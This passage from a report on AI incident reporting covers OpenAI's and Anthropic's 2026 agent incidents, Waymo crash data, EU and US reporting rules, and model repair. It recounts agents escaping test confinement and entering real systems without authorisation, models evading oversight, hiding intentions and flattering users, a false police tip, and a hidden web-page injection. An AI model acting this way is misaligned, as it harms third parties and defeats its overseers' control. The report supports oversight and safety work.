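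The known extent of the problem grew as OpenAI investigated. On 28 July the company added that its agents had entered accounts on four other services, as *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the next day. Within days it had found more cases of agents breaking out of confinement, according to *OpenAI Finds More AI Agents Have Broken Confinement* (PYMNTS, 2026). In *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Collins (2026) accuses the company of concealing another event. A developer that investigates itself also decides when to tell others, though some delay may be reasonable while it works out what happened and warns those affected.

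OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the evidence. On 26 August, it published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). The organisations' three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work is therefore better evidence about what the agents did in July than about why staff had missed the earlier warnings.

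OpenAI could not repair this fault by restoring an older version. It found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, so it has to change the training as well as the test environment. It paused a type of training on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios reported that the company had also delayed its Astra model. OpenAI took these expensive measures only after the agents had damaged another company's security.

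Anthropic found similar incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

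The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read 3,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 12% chance of finding any of the six. But searching all the runs for this particular problem took Anthropic only two days. The records had been available since April, but the company had lacked a reason to search them.

Responsibility for these tests was also divided, because an outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the models had internet access that they should not have had, and neither company was aware of the mistake. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with the practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. It promised to monitor test records more continuously and check its suppliers more closely.

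In September, after those measures, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In a later assessment, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at rates the company called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so the results may not predict how they would act on real systems.

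Both companies had turned off some of the safeguards that protect released models to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These tests are therefore a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way when customers use them. That the companies were slow to notice the behaviour is more relevant to released models, because detection depends on staff and alarms in both settings.

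### Slow to notice, quick to act

In all these cases the delay came mostly before the company recognised the problem.

| Incident | Start | When the company recognised it | Delay | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days | Changed the instructions that night and withdrew the model within two days |
| Longest-running Claude fault of 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About the start of September | Nearly a month | Repaired it by 4 September |
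| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | 8 days | Began stopping the tests that day |
| Earliest of Anthropic's agent incidents | April 2026 | 23–24 July | About three months | Stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |

The eight-day delay at OpenAI would be about eight weeks if counted from the first sighting in May. The table also includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so typical delays could be longer.

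Control over their own systems clearly helped these companies act quickly. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in about a day because every copy ran on computers it controlled. Neither company had to ask a customer's permission to stop a test. The table includes no developer that depended on other operators, so it can't show how much faster these companies were than such a developer. Stopping the damage took much less time than removing its cause, especially when the cause lay in training.

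The evidence that making developers responsible for operations prevents faulty releases is much weaker. OpenAI knew it would have to deal with the consequences of the GPT-4o update but released it anyway because the early ratings were good. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep Claude Code working well, but its tests still missed three problems. Both companies may have caught many other faults before release without the public hearing about them, so we can't conclude that responsibility had no effect. But it plainly didn't give their staff tests for problems they weren't already measuring.

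### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide much better data about harm. The same firm usually develops the driving system and runs the fleet. Crashes are easier to recognise than bad advice, the cars record them, and the firm knows how many miles its cars have driven. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also requires these firms to report crashes, including many with only minor damage.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, excluding those on motorways, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

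| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be as high as about nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, which caused injuries 88 times, against an expected 169.

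Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and official estimates of the distance people drive. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

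Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its cities have little snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in it. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars with fewer safety features. That is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars improve on present traffic, but it doesn't establish that they are safer than a sober professional in a new car. And 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths separately, because American drivers average little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

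Hawkins, a transport editor at The Verge, reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and method so that others can repeat the analysis, and it has published the underlying studies in scientific journals. The crash data still come from Waymo's own reports, although the company would risk action by the regulator if it filed a false one.

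Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, reached the same general conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They examined 736 crashes on public roads in which automated driving was switched on, and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. Of these more serious crashes, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies. Waymo's cars had no human supervisor in 64 of their 89 crashes. They drove about 50 million miles unsupervised, a rate of roughly 1.3 such crashes per million miles.

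The researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. Ten crashes over 50 million miles is a much better record than ten over one million. Even with the mileage, ranking companies by crash rate would be misleading because the rate depends on where the cars drive. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the area of San Francisco where Waymo operates, but only 1.95 in its Phoenix area. A company whose cars drove no better than people could therefore reduce its injury crash rate by about 70% by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix.

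Selection also makes it hard to tell whether Waymo's cars are safer because Waymo runs them itself. Waymo chooses its cities and can keep its cars off the road in bad weather, and it may have better technology than its competitors. A fair test would put the same driving system in two fleets on similar roads, one run by its developer and the other by an independent firm.

Cruise also both developed and operated its driving system, and it handled a serious crash badly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise knew about the dragging from its own recordings but left it out of a report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits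 within weeks of the crash, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the taxi service. Cruise faced serious consequences, but the prospect of facing them had also given it a reason to conceal what it knew.

Waymo also had a fault that its first repair did not fix. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Some cases came after Waymo had changed its software to solve the problem, and in December the company recalled the software. The district had found the cases with cameras on its buses. Although Waymo's cars were full of sensors, an outsider was better able to check whether the repair had worked.

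### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Waymo chose to take on joined responsibility as a business decision, but a British law will require companies to accept much of it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. That operator can be the same company or a different one.

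The Act also deals with the problem that Cruise illustrated, which is that regulators can't rely on a company's financial interest to make it report what its cars have done. Regulators can demand safety information, and a company that withholds it or gives them false information can commit a crime, as can its senior managers. They can also fine the company, require it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

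The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's published comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers in its human figures. Waymo has tested its system against a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far they drive. British regulators will face the same difficulty. The government planned to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027, so it will be some years before anyone can tell from crash records whether this form of responsibility makes cars safer.

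## Ways to bring incidents back to the developer

The school district in Austin had cameras on its buses and knew which company to call, so Waymo learned that its first repair had failed. The hospital in the ointment example may not know which company trained the model. For the developer to hear of the allergic reaction, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the assistant and report it to the right company. Some laws now require such reports, and other channels rely on volunteers.

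### From the hospital to the software firm

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the system's provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities that supervise products on the market. The duty covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring tools, credit scoring and many medical devices. A deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions.

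The provider then has to report to the authorities under Article 73. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must investigate and correct the problem, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

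In the hospital example, the hospital would tell the records-software firm, which would tell the authorities, but neither would tell the model's developer. The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier. The agreement must cover what the supplier gives the provider, such as information and technical access. A developer could also ask for incident reports in it, though the Act doesn't require this.

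The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for the authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. An authority that received similar reports from several software firms could notice that the firms all used the same model, even if each firm had treated the problem as its own.

Most of this has not taken effect yet. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the Act's Chapter III. That chapter contains the deployer's duty to tell the provider about incidents. The provider's own reporting duty, in Article 73, is in a different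 chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. Providers may therefore have to report incidents before deployers have to tell them about any.

The hospital's assistant may also fall outside these rules. If it counts as a medical device, EU device law already requires its manufacturer to report serious incidents, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights. If it is neither a medical device nor otherwise high-risk, the AI Act does not require the hospital to tell anyone about the ointment.

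### Reports that model developers owe

Separate rules apply to the developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | In effect |
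| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal guidance | Developers that train and test agents, to three federal agencies | Agents that break through controls, and near misses | No legal deadline | Voluntary since October 2026 |

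The EU code requires the most from developers. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, an incident report must include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documents for at least five years.

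Under the code, developers must also look for incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users, other companies and the public a clear way to report them. This provision is the most likely to help with the ointment case, because it gives the records-software firm a way to tell the developer what it knows. Even then, the developer would have to report the case to the AI Office only if the reaction was severe enough and the model had played a part in it.

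California requires much less. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert an official in an emergency, but another developer could not work out from it what to test.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was an early test of these laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet the state's threshold. The state's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York adopted the same definition, so its shorter deadline would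 have made no difference. California's choices therefore have consequences beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).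 In October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents, and lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The US federal guidance would have covered the break-in. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An agent that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page falls into a different category. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the cause and strengthen controls before they resume work. The White House has gone further, saying developers must disclose incidents immediately,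 but in October an official was still designing the process.

Like California's, the other American rules in the table would not cover the allergic reaction. Developers therefore depend largely on the EU code and voluntary reports to learn about ordinary harm from bad advice.

It is hard to tell how many reports the rules have produced. California must publish anonymised annual summaries, but only from 2027. Allmendinger and colleagues note that EU providers send their reports to the authorities, not to the public. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, which suggests mandatory reporting has so far added little to public knowledge.

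Strict reporting deadlines also don't make developers detect incidents sooner. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's deadlines also depend on when a company becomes aware of it, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

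### Reports from users and patients

People find many failures that monitoring software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures of a running service, which monitors detect comparatively well, so the share reported by humans is probably higher for bad medical advice.

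One complaint seldom proves that a model has a fault, so Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about a particular system over time and acting when a pattern appears. Vaccine regulators in the United States already do this. If reports of heart inflammation after a vaccine exceed the number regulators would normally expect, they investigate further. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

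In one example, a hospital collects clinicians' reports about a tool that writes notes during appointments. Each report includes the tool's text and the clinician's corrections. If several reports show mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its clinicians that week and report the pattern to the company that makes the tool.

A developer, a customer or an independent body could run an incident-reporting system. The developer can change the model but may want to play down its faults. A customer such as a hospital knows what happened to its patients but sees only its own cases. An independent body can combine reports from many hospitals, but it has to persuade them and the developer to share the technical details. It seems the best place to collect reports of faults in a widely used model, provided it passes them to the developer quickly.

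Existing feedback buttons are a poor substitute. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to examine feedback tools in 32 products. The tools were hard to find, used unclear terms and gave users little reason to respond. In one part of the study, 24 eBay experts rated the tools for qualities such as clarity and ease of navigation. The results are better evidence of how easily people can send feedback than of whether companies act on it.

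A developer also learns very little from a thumbs-down, which could mean that the answer was dangerous or that it was too long. A better form would let users report what happened afterwards, whether anyone was hurt and whether the developer may read the conversation. But a form inside the nurse's software would not reach the patient, who sees only a message from the hospital. The hospital would have to state on the message that AI had helped write it and give the patient a way to report a problem.

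Developers can also search conversations without waiting for complaints. Anthropic's Clio system groups chats by subject to reveal unexpected uses. It covers far more conversations than a complaints form, but it does not identify the ones that users found harmful. The two methods would work well together because developers could learn about a type of failure from a complaint, then search conversations to estimate how many other people had encountered it.

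The developer of an open-weight model has no records of how others use it to search after an incident, even if it is willing to investigate. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers these models in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A victim of such a worm would know only that someone had attacked their computers, so the reporting body would need technical staff to identify the model.

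### Reports from outside researchers

Researchers look for faults deliberately and can usually explain how to reproduce them. In July 2023, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing the attack, which gave the company time to respond. After publication, other developers could test their own models for it.

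Security researchers have long used this procedure for ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt it for a wider range of faults. Their version would include a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a body that passes each report to every affected company, because one attack often works on several foundation models.

Dai and colleagues think researchers' fault reports are useful but incomplete. A company that pays rewards for individual faults usually tries to close each report, and may not check whether 50 of them have a common cause. Researchers are also unlikely to know what a hospital's software leaves out of its prompts. They would probably find a model that ignores an allergy sooner than software that leaves the allergy out of the prompt.

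### Sharing between companies

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding about its approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The deployers of a foundation model can make the same mistake with weaker signals. Suppose people use a model ten million times a day through 20 equally large deployers, and one use in a million causes the same harmful failure. If people report 1% of these 10 daily failures, the deployers together receive one report every 10 days on average.

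| Arrangement | Average wait for the first report | Average wait for the third report | Failures among all users by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 deployers share one channel | 10 days | 30 days | 300 |
| Each deployer keeps its own reports | 200 days for each deployer | 600 days for each deployer | 6,000 |

Even without sharing, one of the 20 deployers gets the first report after about 10 days, but a single report can look like a coincidence. If reports arrive at random, the shared channel has about a 58% chance of receiving at least three by day 30. Without sharing, the chance that at least one deployer has received three by then is about 1%.

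Sharing reports helps more here than a fivefold increase in reporting. If people reported 5% of failures instead of 1%, a deployer that kept its reports to itself would still wait 120 days on average for its third report. The shared channel would receive its third after 30 days, even if people reported only 1%.

The calculation assumes that the fault is in the model and affects all deployers equally. If one records-software firm causes all 10 failures a day by leaving out the allergy page, that firm gets its first report after 10 days, and sharing does not speed this up. But a shared channel would show that all the reports came from one firm's customers, so the developer would know to call that firm before retraining the model. The channel would also receive thousands of unrelated complaints. Three reports about ointment would stand out only if they contained enough detail for somebody to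 recognise the similarity.

Existing agreements between developers are much narrower. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute says the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. It would almost certainly not cover a wrong answer about an allergy. The institute also says it is unclear how companies use the agreement.

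Companies also publish incident reports. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that acted without authorisation or evaded oversight, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Publication can work quickly, since Anthropic found its own agent incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the company decides what to include, and other firms may not recognise their own problem from a short description.

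### What a report about an agent needs

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text, so a report that includes only its final answer may leave out the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to how developers built the system, the circumstances it worked in, and the agent's mistakes in understanding, deciding or acting. Several causes can combine, as when an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could have filtered such instructions better, the deployer could have blocked the page, and the agent should not have obeyed the instruction.

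To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. In practice, a useful report would contain something like this:

| Item | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, standing instructions and settings | Whether other customers could have the same fault |
| Log of inputs, written reasoning and actions | What the agent knew and when it went wrong |
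| Tools and permissions | Whether a tool failed, or the agent had more access than it needed |
| History of recent changes | Whether an update came just before the failure |
| Outcome, and how someone noticed it | How serious the harm was and how long it went unnoticed |

The change history can save the most time. Suppose the records-software firm releases an update on Monday that stops sending the allergy page, and two hospitals report bad drafts on Thursday. An investigator with the change history would check the update first. Without that history, the developer might spend weeks testing a model that had not changed.

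The agent's written reasoning is useful but not always reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some models learned to hide their intentions after developers penalised them for writing about ways to cheat. The record of what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent, is better evidence.

Since such logs can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company puts in its report and what it keeps for investigators who ask. The hospital and the developer would need to agree in advance how long to keep the full log, because investigators can't get it once it has been deleted.

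The victim also has to know whose agent caused the damage. Hugging Face announced an intrusion four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to identify agents, which would let a victim contact the right developer directly.

### How reporting works in other industries

Evidence from medicine suggests that few incidents will be reported. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of harmful drug reactions went unreported. Doctors knew that reporting systems existed, and many had a professional duty to use them. Assuming that only 1% of an AI model's failures are reported is therefore not too pessimistic, particularly when the victim may not know that AI was involved.

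Reporting of faults in medical devices was worse. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress responded in 1990 with a duty much like the one in the AI Act. Hospitals must report deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

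The legal duty to report did not solve the problem. In December 2015, after contaminated endoscopes had infected patients and a surgical tool had spread undetected cancers, the agency inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not sent required reports. Before reporting an injury, a hospital must recognise that a device caused it. Staff may instead blame an infection on the patient's illness or an allergic reaction on the nurse.

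Aviation has had more success getting people to report. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976 and has received more than two million reports. It removes names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

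The number of reports shows that people use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better engines, navigation and training. The system also relies on trained pilots who can recognise a close call, whereas many chatbot users cannot tell when an answer is dangerous.

The best evidence that publicity itself reduces harm comes from American mines. A 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, which Allmendinger and colleagues mention, compared mines whose owners had to put safety records in their filings with the securities regulator with mines whose owners did not have to file. After the requirement began, injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

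The records were already on a government website, so the filings contained nothing new to the mines about their own accidents. The filings brought the information to investors' attention, which apparently gave managers a stronger reason to act. Mine operators report their own injuries, and some could have started to hide them, but citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by about as much as reported injuries.

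An AI developer may not know that its model has hurt anybody, whereas a mine owner knows when a worker has broken a leg. Publishing the developer's incident record would give it a reason to fix known faults but might also discourage it from looking for others. Disclosures can also become uninformative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity in which companies' risk disclosures became less closely related to later breaches after new guidance led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed.

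### Punishment and candour

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to keep quiet once harm has happened.

Suppose a fault would cost a developer $10 million in damages if the victims learned of it. If the developer says nothing, the victims have a 20% chance of finding out, so the expected cost is $2 million. If it files a public report, the chance rises to 60% and the expected cost to $6 million. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper, because a developer that stays silent has only a 20% chance of paying it. California and New York cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence.

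Now suppose the law keeps the report confidential, so that filing it raises the chance of discovery only from 20% to 21%. Reporting costs the developer $2.1 million and staying silent costs $2.2 million including the fine, so the developer reports. Confidentiality therefore produces more information for preventing future injuries, but the people already hurt find out in only 21% of cases, compared with 60% after a public report.

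Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report mistakes can greatly increase reporting. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own risked punishment. A new law then protected controllers who reported and made it an offence not to. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the law. Controllers had evidently known about far more problems than they had reported. Because the law made both changes at once, the figures don't show which mattered more.

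GovAI recommends testing similar protection for AI developers, along with mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious events. Near misses are a good place to start because nobody has been harmed, so keeping a report confidential doesn't deprive a victim of evidence. Protection for a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model would be much harder to justify.

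A law can also protect the report without protecting the underlying facts. Under a 2005 American law, courts generally cannot obtain the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's analysis but let courts obtain the developer's original logs. Patients would need to know that there were logs to ask for, so the law would also have to require hospitals to tell injured patients when AI had contributed to their care.

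Aviation's protections mainly cover the individuals who made or saw a mistake, not the companies that build aircraft. In the ointment case, that individual is the nurse, who may be the only one who knows that the draft omitted the allergy. To report it, she has to admit that she approved the message without opening the chart. If she expects to be disciplined, she may describe the reaction as her own oversight or say nothing about the draft. Promising the developer immunity would not change that, because the developer cannot report an omission it never hears about.

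## Turning reports into changes to the model

A report prevents further harm only if somebody removes the fault, which can take much longer than finding it. Software security gives a rough idea of the gap. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has let selected organisations use its strongest models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but had no fix recorded.

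These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November, 629 of them with a released fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher number of fixes includes those from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The share with a fix rose from 6% in May (97 of 1,596, according to figures quoted by Openwall, 2026) to 12% in November. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to fix the flaws.

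Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two totals may cover very different kinds of problem, but a company can order repairs to its own systems rather than having to ask someone else to make them.

Checking reports also takes time. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic now sends some reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. An AI developer that makes complaining easier without hiring people to check the complaints could end up with a similar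 backlog.

### One report, step by step

In the ointment case, suppose the hospital tells the records-software firm about the allergic reaction and the firm tells the model's developer. The report first has to reach the right team. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, provides a channel for security flaws but generally excludes adversarial testing of the company's models and problems with their content, so a report of dangerous advice needs another route.

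Someone with medical knowledge then confirms that the advice was dangerous for this patient and looks for similar reports. An engineer tries to reproduce the draft on the same version of the model, which may not be the version the customer thinks it used. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, sometimes answered prompts to Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic's filters had flagged. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An engineer who missed that entry would test the wrong model.

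The engineer needs to ask the same question more than once, because a model can answer it differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, ten attempts have only an 18% chance of producing one. The engineer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance.

To find the cause, the engineer can change one part of the exchange at a time. The results might look like this:

| Version of the exchange | Dangerous drafts in 200 attempts | What the result suggests |
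|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | The engineer can reproduce the fault |
| With the allergy page added | 30 | The missing page caused most of the problem |
| Also without an instruction to keep drafts under 50 words | 4 | The word limit made the model leave out warnings |
| Also with the previous version of the model | 4 | The latest update did not cause the rest |

Here the records-software firm has to restore the page and change its instruction, and the developer has to address the 2% of drafts in which the model still overlooks an allergy. If the developer had stopped after the second test, it might have retrained the model to correct a fault caused mostly by a word limit.

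Connected tools can cause faults that come and go. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders but gives generic advice when a usage limit blocks the lookup. An engineer who repeated the exchange when usage was below the limit would find nothing wrong. They also mention that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. Users could easily have blamed its training, the effects of which are much harder to reverse.

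### Why model faults are hard to isolate

The developers of the checkout service in the earlier example could find the faulty code and rewrite it, but a model has no line of code that handles allergies. The same parameters help produce its answers about ointment, tax and poetry, so an engineer can't simply read them to find the mistake or change them for only one subject. Researchers have tried editing parameters directly, but Ezell and colleagues cite work in which some edits made models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

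Finding out which change caused a fault also takes more work for a model than for ordinary code. If five code changes went live together, a team can switch each one off and test the service again within minutes. If a model update combined five changes to its training, the developer may have to train a new version for each test. Five extra versions would show what happens without each change, but testing every combination would require 32 versions in total. Combinations matter because changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault together, which was OpenAI's early explanation for GPT-4o's flattery.

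### What each repair costs

The developer can then choose among several repairs, and may use a quick one while it works on a better one.

| Repair | How soon it can work | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks certain requests or answers | Hours to days | Stops some harmless requests and misses unusual wording |
| Changed instructions | Hours | Can affect unrelated conversations |
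| Retraining | Often weeks | Costs the most to build and test, and may cause new faults |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Loses improvements, and fails if the old version has the same fault |
| Withdrawal | Hours for a hosted model | Takes the model away from everyone who relies on it |

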